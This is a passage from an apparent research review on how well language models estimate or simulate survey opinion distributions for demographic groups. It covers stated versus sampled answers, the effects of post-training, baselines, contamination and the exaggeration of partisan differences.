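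Even the base models failed on both targets with five unequal options in all three families that Jang and colleagues compared. But post-training made the models even worse at sampling, which complicates any comparison of simulated survey answers before and after it. An assistant could give a less accurate spread of answers than its base model because it had become worse at sampling from any distribution, even if it had lost nothing it had learned about the public.

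### How much of the survey gap this explains

Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 OpinionQA questions. In one condition, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, described in the prompts by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it stated the overall shares in a single response, without personas. The simulated answers missed the real shares by 0.46, while the stated estimates missed them by 0.22. Matching the personas to Pew's respondents did not reduce the error. The researchers also ran some combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of them.

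GPT-4o described artificial distributions given in the prompt to within 0.03, so trouble with writing percentages can explain very little of the 0.22 error. Nearly all of it must come from inaccurate knowledge of how people answer. With a plain sampling prompt, GPT-4o missed the artificial targets by 0.52, so a general failure to sample could produce the 0.46 error without any suppression of opinions. The survey and artificial distributions have different shapes, so subtracting one error from the other would not show how much of the 0.46 is due to suppression.

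GPT-4o's errors in stating a population's answers were almost uncorrelated across questions with its errors in simulating them (0.008), so it was no better at simulating the answers it could describe well. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that sampling does not fail for lack of knowledge. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't favour a sampling failure over suppression, because an assistant that replaced what it knew with a fixed opinion could show the same pattern.

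Some of the narrowness may not be a failure. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a description choose A and 40% choose B. To predict as many individual answers correctly as possible, a model should answer A every time, and it would be right 60% of the time. If it instead answered at random, with A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, it would be right only 52% of the time. The best individual predictions therefore add up to a population that is far too uniform. A prompt that describes one person and asks for one answer does not specify whether the researcher wants a best guess or a random draw.

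Results from larger comparisons fit this explanation. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using American and German political surveys and 32 million simulated responses. Making the model choose a single option worked best overall for predicting individuals. Having the model state percentages for each person and then averaging them worked best for matching the distribution of answers in a group. Letting the model reason first did not consistently help. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on economic games and personality questionnaires. The general-purpose models underestimated how much people differ, although they predicted the average more accurately than models trained specifically on behavioural data.

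Jang and colleagues also recovered some of the missing variety without asking for percentages. They changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona between calls, which reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. Adding almost any variety to such narrow answers would reduce the error, so they checked whether the new variety was more than noise. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans became more like the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68). In two open models, the combined answers moved towards the distribution the same model states, and ended up closer to it than to an even spread. The single answers therefore do contain some information about the population, but it doesn't show when the prompt is fixed.

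### What "knowledge" and "behavior" measure

Liu and colleagues call a model's stated estimates its "knowledge" and its token probabilities its "behavior". Their own results make it hard to maintain what these labels suggest, that the estimates reveal what the model has learned and the probabilities reveal what it does with that learning. They tested three open models on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions.

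| | People | Stated estimates | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized entropy | 0.766 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.17–0.51 |
| Match with the whole distribution | | 0.84–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Match with the top answer | | 0.77–0.81 | 0.75–0.81 |

Normalized entropy, the 0-to-1 scale of how evenly answers are spread, is calculated over n options as

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i) / log n.

A 40/30/20/10 split has a normalized entropy of 0.92, and a 90/5/4/1 split has one of 0.30. The models' entropies come from prompts that don't name a country, while the two rows below come from prompts that name one. For both kinds of match, 1 is a perfect score, and an answer next to the right one on the scale gets partial credit.

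Stated estimates match the whole distribution better than sampled answers do, but the two methods are about equally good at picking the most common answer. The advantage of stated estimates therefore comes from how they spread probability across the answers. They are flat, which helps on this survey because people's answers are fairly evenly spread.

#### Why Mongolia came second

Mongolia shows how far a flat shape can go. Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries and regions by how well their answers matched the stated estimates of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model with almost no Mongolian text in its training data. Mongolia came second. The explanation is in the scores that a flat guess would get:

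| Country | Stated estimate | Flat guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

Mongolians' answers are close to evenly spread, so a flat distribution matches them well. The model's improvement over a flat guess was nearly four times as large for the United States as for Mongolia. The prompt for this ranking also named no country. The model gave one set of percentages, which Liu and colleagues compared with every country's answers, so even a large improvement for Mongolia would not have been evidence that the model knew anything about Mongolians in particular.

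Their solution is to mix the two distributions, giving the token probabilities just enough weight that the top answer usually matches the model's most likely token. With this mixture, Mongolia falls to tenth place for the same model. Across six models and the three datasets of Meister and colleagues' benchmark, the top answers agree 96% of the time, up from 72%. The mixture may better describe how the model answers, but it is a worse estimate of the population, with the average distance from people's answers rising from 0.288 to 0.338.

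#### Two outputs for two questions

Liu and colleagues also compared their country scores with an independent test of everyday cultural knowledge, which covered 11 of the countries. A better measure of a model's knowledge should match people's answers more closely in countries where the model has more cultural knowledge. In 9 of 12 comparisons, cultural knowledge correlated more strongly with how well the model's token probabilities matched people's answers than with how well its stated estimates did. This is evidence against treating stated estimates as the direct measure of a model's knowledge, but 11 countries are too few to settle the question, and the country scores again came from prompts that named no country.

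A stated estimate also depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. When Meister and colleagues tested older and smaller models, Llama-2-70B wrote percentages in the required format 97% of the time but produced the sequence of 30 letters only 3% of the time. Llama-3-8B succeeded at each less than half the time. A model could therefore fail to state a distribution for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about a group. This is a particular concern for base models. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base models' stated estimates with those of the post-trained versions.

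The label "behavior" is also too broad, because it refers only to the first token of a reply that the prompt limits to a single letter. Ahnert and colleagues note that this token can indicate a different option from the one a model chooses when it answers freely.

The two prompts are also different questions, although naming a group brings "What do you think?" closer to "How do people divide on this?" For countries, Liu and colleagues request an answer from, for example, "a typical respondent from Mongolia". Putting nearly all the probability on the most common answer is a sensible response to that request, even for a model with exact knowledge of how Mongolians divide.

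A model that did this would at least choose the option it states has the highest share. So would a model that could not sample and always gave the most likely answer, as Yang and Zhang's models did with two options. But with the group named, the top answers differed on 37% of the World Values Survey questions, so neither explanation is enough for those cases. Many of the disagreements could be near ties, because the leading option in a flat estimate may be only a point or two ahead. Others could come from the models' preference for certain option letters. The assistant's own default answer may also be affecting the answers it gives as a member of the group, which would be a real conflict between what the model states about a group and how it answers for that group. The overall rate of disagreement does not distinguish between these possibilities.

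## Whether accurate estimates show knowledge of particular groups

Suppose a model estimates that 55% of Republicans support a policy and a poll finds 58%. The model may have learned how Republicans answer that question. It may also have guessed something close to an even split, relied on how Americans in general answer, reproduced a published poll from its training data, or repeated what other people believe about Republicans. Any of these can produce an accurate estimate, so accuracy alone doesn't show knowledge of the group.

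### Flat guesses and survey averages

The easiest explanation to rule out is a flat guess, which gives every answer an equal share. GPT-4's stated estimates for named US groups were far closer to the real answers than equal shares would be, whereas Mongolia's high ranking came mostly from flatness. But a model can beat a flat guess with only a rough idea of how people answer in general, such as that most people trust their family, whichever party they vote for.

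A stricter baseline assigns every group the answer shares of the whole survey. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, used it to test three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. With persona prompts, the models' answers for these groups were less accurate than the baseline. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

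This baseline is harder to beat than it looks because it uses the survey's real results, which the model doesn't have. If 50% of all adults and 60% of Democrats choose A, the baseline estimates 50% for Democrats and is off by 10 points. A model that estimates 38% for all adults and 48% for Democrats is off by 12 points for Democrats, even though it gets the difference between Democrats and all adults right. A model can therefore be less accurate than the survey average and still contain accurate information about how a group differs.

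Doudkin (2026), who works for a company with a commercial interest in simulated survey panels, separated these two kinds of error in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. The test used 13 options about recent life events, such as marrying or visiting an emergency room, from a large US election survey. Two models estimated how likely each event was for people in 30 narrow demographic groups, for which nobody had published the real figures. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

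| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimates | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| National figures used for every group | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Model's estimates, corrected with data from ten groups | 4.4 | 2.8 |

Both models' estimates were less accurate than the national figures. Yet for a typical event, their estimates varied across groups much as the real figures did, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.86. Much of the error came from estimating an event too high or too low for every group. Doudkin corrected this with one constant per event, estimated from ten groups and tested on the others, and both models were then more accurate than the national figures. The same correction did not improve the national figures, so the extra data alone cannot explain the gain.

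The correlations are somewhat inflated because Doudkin chose groups that differ widely. They are also for life events, not opinions. Still, the models evidently had some knowledge of how the groups differ, which a comparison of raw errors would have missed. On a second set of questions from the same survey, two of four models came closer to the groups' answers than the national figures did, without any correction.

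### Poll results in the training data

A model can give accurate percentages by repeating a poll that was in its training text. Researchers can rule this out by asking about events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training data end, or by using poll results that nobody has published.

The polling firm Verasight has run several tests with new or rarely asked questions. It sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in showing that simulated surveys fail. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) gave OpenAI models descriptions of 1,500 of the firm's respondents and had the models answer for them. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) used a newer model and 52 questions on six topics. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) created 1,000 simulated people from census records and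 had the model assign a probability to each person's possible answers.

The errors below are average differences in percentage points across the answer options. The zoning figure is calculated from the shares Morris reports.

| Test | Model | Lower errors | Higher errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | GPT-4o-mini | Trump approval: 4 | Local zoning rules: 21 |
| Morris and Leff | GPT-5.2 | Politics: 12.1 | Health care: 23.4 |
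| Morris and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Vote for Congress: 1.8; Trump approval: 2.1 | Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela: 12.8 |

On zoning, GPT-4o-mini got the order of the answers wrong. In its simulation, 59% of people wanted to limit local rules so that developers could build more homes, compared with 28% in the real survey. None of the simulated people answered "don't know", although 29% of real people did.

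The errors on individual questions don't quite fit the explanation that the model repeats published polls, though the results as a whole look consistent with it. GPT-5.4 missed by only 4.6 points on the US military operation in Iran, which was then very recent, and by 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC, a much older question. Morris and colleagues argue that the model does well where a person's party and past vote largely determine the answer. That would explain both results, and answering this way requires some knowledge of how partisans think. The good scores are also partly due to the prompt, which included roughly how many people answer "don't know" to each kind of question.

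Pew Research Center ran a bigger test, described in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 questions on behalf of thousands of real respondents, using detailed profiles of them. Its results differed from the real ones by 12 points on average. The average error was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before (Pew Research Center, *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions*, 2026). If repeating published results had helped much, the error on these older questions should have been lower.

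A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) covers several questions with a long public record, including whether people are dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country. Among real respondents, 69% were dissatisfied, while Opus estimated 70% and GPT-5.1 estimated 100%. If both models had drawn on the published figures, their estimates should have been closer to each other.

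But this is weak evidence about stated estimates. A model that has seen the figure "37% approve" can write it down when asked for a percentage, but can't easily use it when answering as one person. When Doudkin asked models for national percentages without personas, they missed the published results by 6.3 points on average, compared with 12.4 for panels of simulated respondents choosing their own answers. On three demographic groups whose figures were unpublished, the direct estimates missed by 7.5 points, while using the national figures for each group would have missed by 7.0. The error was only slightly higher on unpublished data, so copying published tables probably doesn't account for most of the accuracy, although the two comparisons used partly different questions.

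Even where a model has learned a group's opinions, that knowledge can be out of date. Opus estimated Trump's approval at 46% in both January and April 2026, when the real figures were 37% and 34%. Pew Research Center had last found approval that high in February 2025. The later decline came mainly from Republicans, and by April the model overstated their approval by 19 points.

Elections provide another check because a model cannot be trained on the results beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with averages of real polls in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for the real ones. But states tend to vote much as they did last time, so a model can estimate the margin fairly accurately with little knowledge of current opinion.

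### False hints about the answer

An estimate can also rest on clues in the prompt. A model may be able to infer much about the sixth distribution from the five examples that Meister and colleagues supplied. *Reliability of Distribution Predictions by LLMs* (Suzuki, Katayama and colleagues, 2025), a student research workshop paper, tested whether models would follow clues that were wrong.

Researchers took 714 three-option questions from Japanese online news polls and gave ten open models accurate hints, such as the order of the options by popularity. Every model's estimates improved. The researchers then altered the poll results, gave the models hints based on the altered versions, and measured how closely the estimates followed the hints. For example, when a poll asked who would win baseball's World Series, 81% chose the Dodgers, 14% the Yankees and 5% "not sure". In the reversed version,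 81% chose "not sure" and 5% the Dodgers. A model that relied entirely on the prompt should follow false hints as closely as true ones.

Many models followed the reversed hints less closely, and this effect was stronger in larger models. In OLMo-2, it was also stronger after direct preference optimization than after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training can therefore make a model rely more on its own knowledge when it states a distribution, even though such training narrows its default answers.

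However, the knowledge involved may be very general. To doubt that 81% of people answered "not sure", a model only needs to have learned that few people choose such options. A model that follows a false hint may be obeying the prompt, whatever it has learned about the topic. None of the questions concerned a particular group. A test of group knowledge could swap the figures for Democrats and Republicans. Both sets of numbers would still be plausible, so a model would need to know something about the parties to notice the mistake.

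### Estimates that have to fit together

Researchers can detect some errors without survey data. If 40% of men and 60% of women agree with a statement, the share of men and women combined who agree must lie between 40% and 60%. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, checked whether models' answers satisfy this constraint. They had six models rate how much claims about abortion, illegal immigration, Black Americans and LGBTQ people might harm particular groups. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person.

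For each claim, the average rating should satisfy

μ_average = q μ_men + (1 − q) μ_women,

where μ is a mean rating and q, the share of men, lies between 0 and 1. The weaker test lets q differ from claim to claim, so it only requires the average to lie between the two groups. The researchers tried four wordings for the average person, which gave 96 combinations of model, topic and wording. Only 12 of them were compatible with the average lying between the groups on at least 80% of claims. The stricter test requires one value of q for all claims on a topic, as there would be if the answers described a single population. Only 19 combinations met that requirement.

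Some of these failures may not be serious. When a model gives men and women almost the same rating, a tiny fluctuation can push the average outside the range between the two. GPT-5-mini's ratings for women and men on abortion claims differed by only 0.10 on average. The ratings also came from simulated answers, and a model might do better if it stated percentages for each group.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) offers an explanation for such inconsistencies, arguing that a persona prompt produces the typical view associated with a group in the training text. The model constructs the views of "women" and "people" separately, so the two need not agree.

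Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because group figures can fit the total and still be wrong. In Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the two always fit because both are calculated from the same simulated respondents, each of whom belongs to a party, an age group and so on. The results were still wrong by 12 points on average.

### Members' views and outsiders' views

People who write about politics or work seldom mention their own race or disability. Text that does name a group often comes from people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that a model told to answer as a member of a group may therefore reproduce what outsiders think of that group.

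To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people and collected two kinds of human answers for 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then measured which set of answers was more similar to those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They used six measures of similarity so that a result would not depend on any one.

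The results varied widely by group and question. When the question was what life is like for a member of the group, answers given as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On questions where identity is relevant but does not define the topic, such as immigration, the effect mostly disappeared for White people (15 of 48) but remained for the other two groups (27 and 32 of 48). For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border, which seems like a sighted person's idea of what a blind person would say. There was no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

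Replacing the label "Black man" with a name typical of the group, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the answers closer to those of real members. This supports the explanation, since authors' names appear next to their own writing more often than labels for their identity do. It also means that a poor answer to a labelled persona doesn't prove that the model lacks knowledge of the group's own views, because the label may just be a bad way of eliciting them.

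The outsider's view of a political party would presumably be a caricature, and models do exaggerate the differences between parties. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions for Democrats and Republicans with survey results and with human participants' predictions. The models generally got the direction of the difference right but made it larger than it was in either the survey results or the human predictions, so they were not simply repeating what people believe about the parties.

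However, whether a model seems to stereotype a party can depend on how researchers ask for its answers. In the Pew Research Center experiment, 95% of simulated Republicans had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real ones. A model that gives the most likely answer for each Republican would produce a figure like that even if it had learned the 58% perfectly. By contrast, Morris and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 pulled both parties towards an even split when it stated probabilities for each person. Its average errors were 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, although they partly cancelled out in the national totals.

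Other errors are harder to attribute to the method. Among Republicans, 67% consider it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces. Giving each simulated Republican the most likely answer should have pushed that figure up, but the simulated figure was 35%. Among Hispanic adults, 43% were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 97% of simulated Hispanic adults. In both cases, the model seems to have been wrong about the group.

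### Which answers go together

A model could get every percentage right for a group and still not know how its members' opinions combine. Suppose half of a group supports stricter gun laws and half supports higher taxes. The same people might support both policies, or the two halves might not overlap at all. Support for each policy is 50% in either case, so testing a model on one question at a time can't show whether it knows which is true.

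In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked at how answers to different questions in the World Values Survey relate to one another. They compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT as ways of making a small model, Phi-3-mini, answer for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. OpinionGPT is a set of versions of Phi-3-mini, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts meant to represent one group.

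For each pair of questions, the researchers calculated whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They then correlated the resulting pattern with the pattern among real respondents:

| | Single questions | Broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Real answers, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of respondents compared with the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

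For most groups, OpinionGPT matched the answer shares on individual questions better than persona prompting did. Persona prompting better reproduced how answers to different questions relate, though neither method came close to the real relationships. Matching the answer shares on individual questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will also match how the answers relate.

The study's correlations run across the averages of ten groups, so it doesn't quite test which opinions go together in the same people. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave three open models individual Taiwanese respondents' answers to some questions in an election survey and had them predict the same people's answers to others. The models were right 52% of the time, within 6 points of a statistical model trained on people from the same population. Accuracy ranged from 67% on partisan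 attitudes to 23% on Taiwan's sovereignty. The language models had no such training on the survey, so they must have learned something from text about which political opinions go together.

Models may have learned to link people's opinions too strongly to their politics. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. A model that gave each simulated person the most likely answer would also exaggerate these links, so the figures don't show how strong the models would estimate the links to be if asked directly.

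### What the best-known results have passed

Meister and colleagues' benchmark is the best-known evidence that models can state how a group answers. GPT-4 scored well on its political questions, but it is unclear how much of that accuracy came from knowing how Americans in general answer, and the Pew polls behind the questions were already public. The book ratings are a better test of recall because the researchers collected them themselves. The models estimated named groups' ratings poorly, which is some evidence against knowledge of particular groups, although taste in books may be harder to predict than political opinion.

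GPT-5.4's estimates of Trump's national approval and the national vote for Congress are impressively close. They are much weaker evidence that the model knows the opinions of particular groups, because its average errors for each party are large.

Doudkin's corrected estimates matched unpublished group figures more closely than the national average did. But the estimates were of life events, not opinions, and the correction required real data from some of the groups. No result described here shows a model doing the same for opinions without such data.

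## Answering as a member of a group, before and after post-training

Most of the models that did poorly at answering for particular groups were post-trained assistants, but persona prompting gained its early reputation with a base model. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, to stand in for participants in American election surveys.

### Silicon sampling with a base model

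For each real participant, Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person description, or backstory, and let GPT-3 continue the text. They called this silicon sampling. The method does not need training data that represent the public fairly. If B stands for a backstory, then

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | B) P(B),

where the sum runs over all backstories. The model supplies P(answer | B), which is how people who fit the description answer, and the survey supplies P(B), which is how common such people are.

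In their main test, the backstory included the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and interest in politics. It ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the two main candidates' names.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican vote, survey participants | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
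| Republican vote, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Same vote as the person described | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same vote, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Same vote, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it can't have been repeating the 2020 results. But the backstories named the person's party, which makes a strong partisan's vote easy to guess. For independents who lean towards neither party, GPT-3 did little better than chance. The agreement figures also don't measure how confident the model was, because the researchers counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote, whether it was 51% or 99%.

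In two other tests, GPT-3, a base model, did not exaggerate the partisanship of the people it simulated. In one, the model listed four words to describe each party's supporters, as survey participants had done. Readers guessed the party of the human writers correctly 60% of the time and that of GPT-3's simulated writers 53% of the time, so the simulated lists were somewhat less partisan. In the other, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how closely answers to different questions were related. The values for GPT-3's answers differed from those for the real answers by only 0.026 on average.

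### What personas added on OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues tried personas on a wider range of opinions, with both base and post-trained models. They used 500 highly contentious questions and 22 groups. The prompt could present the group as an answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as an answer to a biographical question, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. They scored the match between the model's token probabilities and the group's answers as

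1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, so 1 is a perfect match. For each question, they kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the real answers. Someone who did not already have the survey results could not make that choice, so the scores are somewhat flattering.

Personas modestly improved the scores of all the models except ada, a small base model, but they tended to raise every group's score by a similar amount. A model that matched some groups poorly by default still matched those groups worse than other groups.

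Scores like these do not measure knowledge well. Without any persona, ada scored higher than the far larger base model davinci for every ideological group, with scores between 0.79 and 0.82. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. It seems unlikely that ada had the most knowledge of American politics. Its answers may have been spread out more evenly, which would also fit with its failure to respond to personas.

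To find out what text-davinci-003 was matching instead, Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with each ideological group's real distribution and with a sharpened version that put most of the weight on the group's most common answer. The model had moved towards the most common answers of liberals and moderates. Its answers roughly captured what people in these groups usually say but left out the many who say something else.

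### Matched pairs on the same poll

Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 gives only a rough idea of what post-training changed, because the two are not a matched pair. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, with their own post-trained versions. They used 59 four-option questions from a September 2019 Pew Research Center poll on economic inequality. The models answered for Americans in general, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

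The researchers prompted base models with the beginning of an interview, in which the participant stated an attribute, such as "I am a Democrat", and the interviewer then asked the survey question. They instructed post-trained models to answer as a person with that attribute. Each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the options, and a judge model sorted the replies. Only about 80% to 90% of the base models' replies were usable, because they often went off topic. The researchers sampled the post-trained models at temperature 1.5 to encourage variety.

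To get stated estimates, the researchers instructed the post-trained models to return percentages. They had the base models complete a half-written list that began with option A, and averaged several completions. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the seven conditions.

| | Simulated, base | Simulated, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
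|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | 0.142 |
| Flat guess | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training made the simulated answers worse in all three pairs and all seven conditions, despite the high temperature. It improved the stated estimates of Qwen and the larger Olmo but not those of the smaller Olmo.

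The base models were not consistently more accurate at either stating a distribution or simulating answers from it. Qwen's base model was slightly better at stating, and the smaller Olmo base model was slightly better at simulating. After post-training, the simulated answers had errors 0.09 to 0.25 larger than the stated estimates did. Post-training therefore produced most of the large gap in these models, much more by making simulation worse than by making the stated estimates better.

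The base models did not simulate the public well. On total variation distance, they beat a flat guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Six of those 11 were for Democrats and very liberal people, whose answers to these questions are far from evenly spread. No base model beat the flat guess for Republicans or very conservative people. Sampling error explains little of this, since with 100 answers it adds only about 0.01 to distances of this size. On Wasserstein distance, the base models beat the flat guess in 20 of 21 comparisons, so when they put weight on the wrong option, it was usually a neighbouring one.

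#### Estimates for liberals and conservatives

The averages also hide a political difference in the stated estimates. For very conservative people, the estimates became less accurate after post-training in all three pairs:

| Stated estimates | Very liberal, base | Very liberal, post-trained | Very conservative, base | Very conservative, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.300 | 0.223 | 0.237 | 0.258 |
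| Olmo 3 7B | 0.365 | 0.387 | 0.268 | 0.370 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.273 | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.215 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.119 | | 0.174 |
| Flat guess | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

The smaller Olmo's estimates for Americans in general improved a great deal, from 0.235 to 0.175. Its average was poor because of its estimates for specific groups, especially very conservative people. Claude Opus 4.6's error was 65% lower than the flat guess's for very liberal people, but only 26% lower for very conservative people. Whether post-training caused that difference is unknown because Anthropic has not released the base model.

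These results come from a single 2019 poll on economics, where party matters a lot. The base models might separate groups less well on topics that divide the parties less. The models were also trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, so some errors by both base and post-trained models may reflect changes in opinion since the poll.

### Differences between groups that are too large

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six named groups were in people's answers and in each model's simulated answers. The base models shrank these distances to between 66% and 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models probably shrank the distances somewhat more than these figures show, because with only 100 answers per group, even identical groups would differ somewhat by chance.

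The base models also seemed better at reproducing which groups are close and which are far apart, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. This result is less certain because the correlations use only 15 pairs, all formed from the same six groups, and the larger Olmo scored almost the same before and after post-training (0.607 and 0.593).

Exaggerated differences look like stereotyping, but a model can also exaggerate them by giving the more common answer too often. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose A over B. If a model knows both figures but samples at a temperature of one third, or has narrowed to the same degree, the difference nearly triples:

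| | Democrats choosing A | Republicans choosing A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Narrowed | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Always the leading answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| People | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Narrowed | 98% | 77% | 21 points |
| Always the leading answer | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

When both groups prefer the same answer, narrowing barely changes the difference between their answers, and complete narrowing removes it. A narrowed model should therefore exaggerate group differences on some questions and erase them on others. The doubling that Grief-Albert and colleagues found does not by itself show that post-training distorted the models' picture of the groups.

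#### Current models

The exaggeration persists in newer models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three recent models on three US surveys, giving each simulated person the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real respondent. The table shows the results for a survey on five policy issues, including climate change, taxes and veterans' care. A value of 1 means the model matches people.

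| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure. It answered all of a person's questions in one reply, which might have made its answers more politically consistent, but an experiment in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) makes this explanation less likely. GPT-5.4 stood in for 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, either in many small requests or in one large one. The large request did at least as well as the small ones. Both methods got average opinions moderately right but understated how much people differ.

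Bang and colleagues tried several common remedies, including higher temperatures, richer backstories and a reminder that real people often hold mixed views. These weakened the correlations between issues mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Real people interviewed again after ten days mostly gave the same answers, but with the remedies, Qwen's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent. More variety in the totals can therefore come from simulated people changing their answers at random rather than from disagreement between them.

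Their own method gives each simulated person a stable level of interest in politics, a set of values and particular disagreements with their party. The researchers then sharpen the answers and adjust them to match published results for each party. With Qwen, this reduced the correlation between issues to 1.10 times the human level and brought consistency to 95% of the human level. The model can evidently play someone who disagrees with their party when the prompt describes such a person. But the researchers supplied the disagreements and the party totals, so the result does not show that the model contained information about how common such people are.

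#### Base models can exaggerate too

Bang and colleagues did not test the matching base models, so their results can't show that post-training caused the exaggeration. There is also evidence that post-training isn't always needed for it. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) tested large base models on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, including whether they think their opponents would use violence or illegal means to benefit their own party. When given backstories, often longer than 20,000 tokens, the models matched each party's answers more closely than with other persona methods.

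One of those other methods, Generative Agent, reproduced the average difference between the parties well but overstated Cohen's d by more than 50%. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, so if the averages were about right, the spread within each party must have been less than about two thirds of its real size. The simulated members of a party were too alike even though no post-training had narrowed the model.

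Not all post-trained models exaggerate, either. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* found that models generally overstated party differences, but Llama3-8b was an exception. Exaggeration depends on how the researcher describes the person as well as how the developer trained the model.

### Consensus and division

The damage may depend on how divided people are. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and economic choices. They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Their score measures how much of a flat guess's error a model removes:

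S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)).

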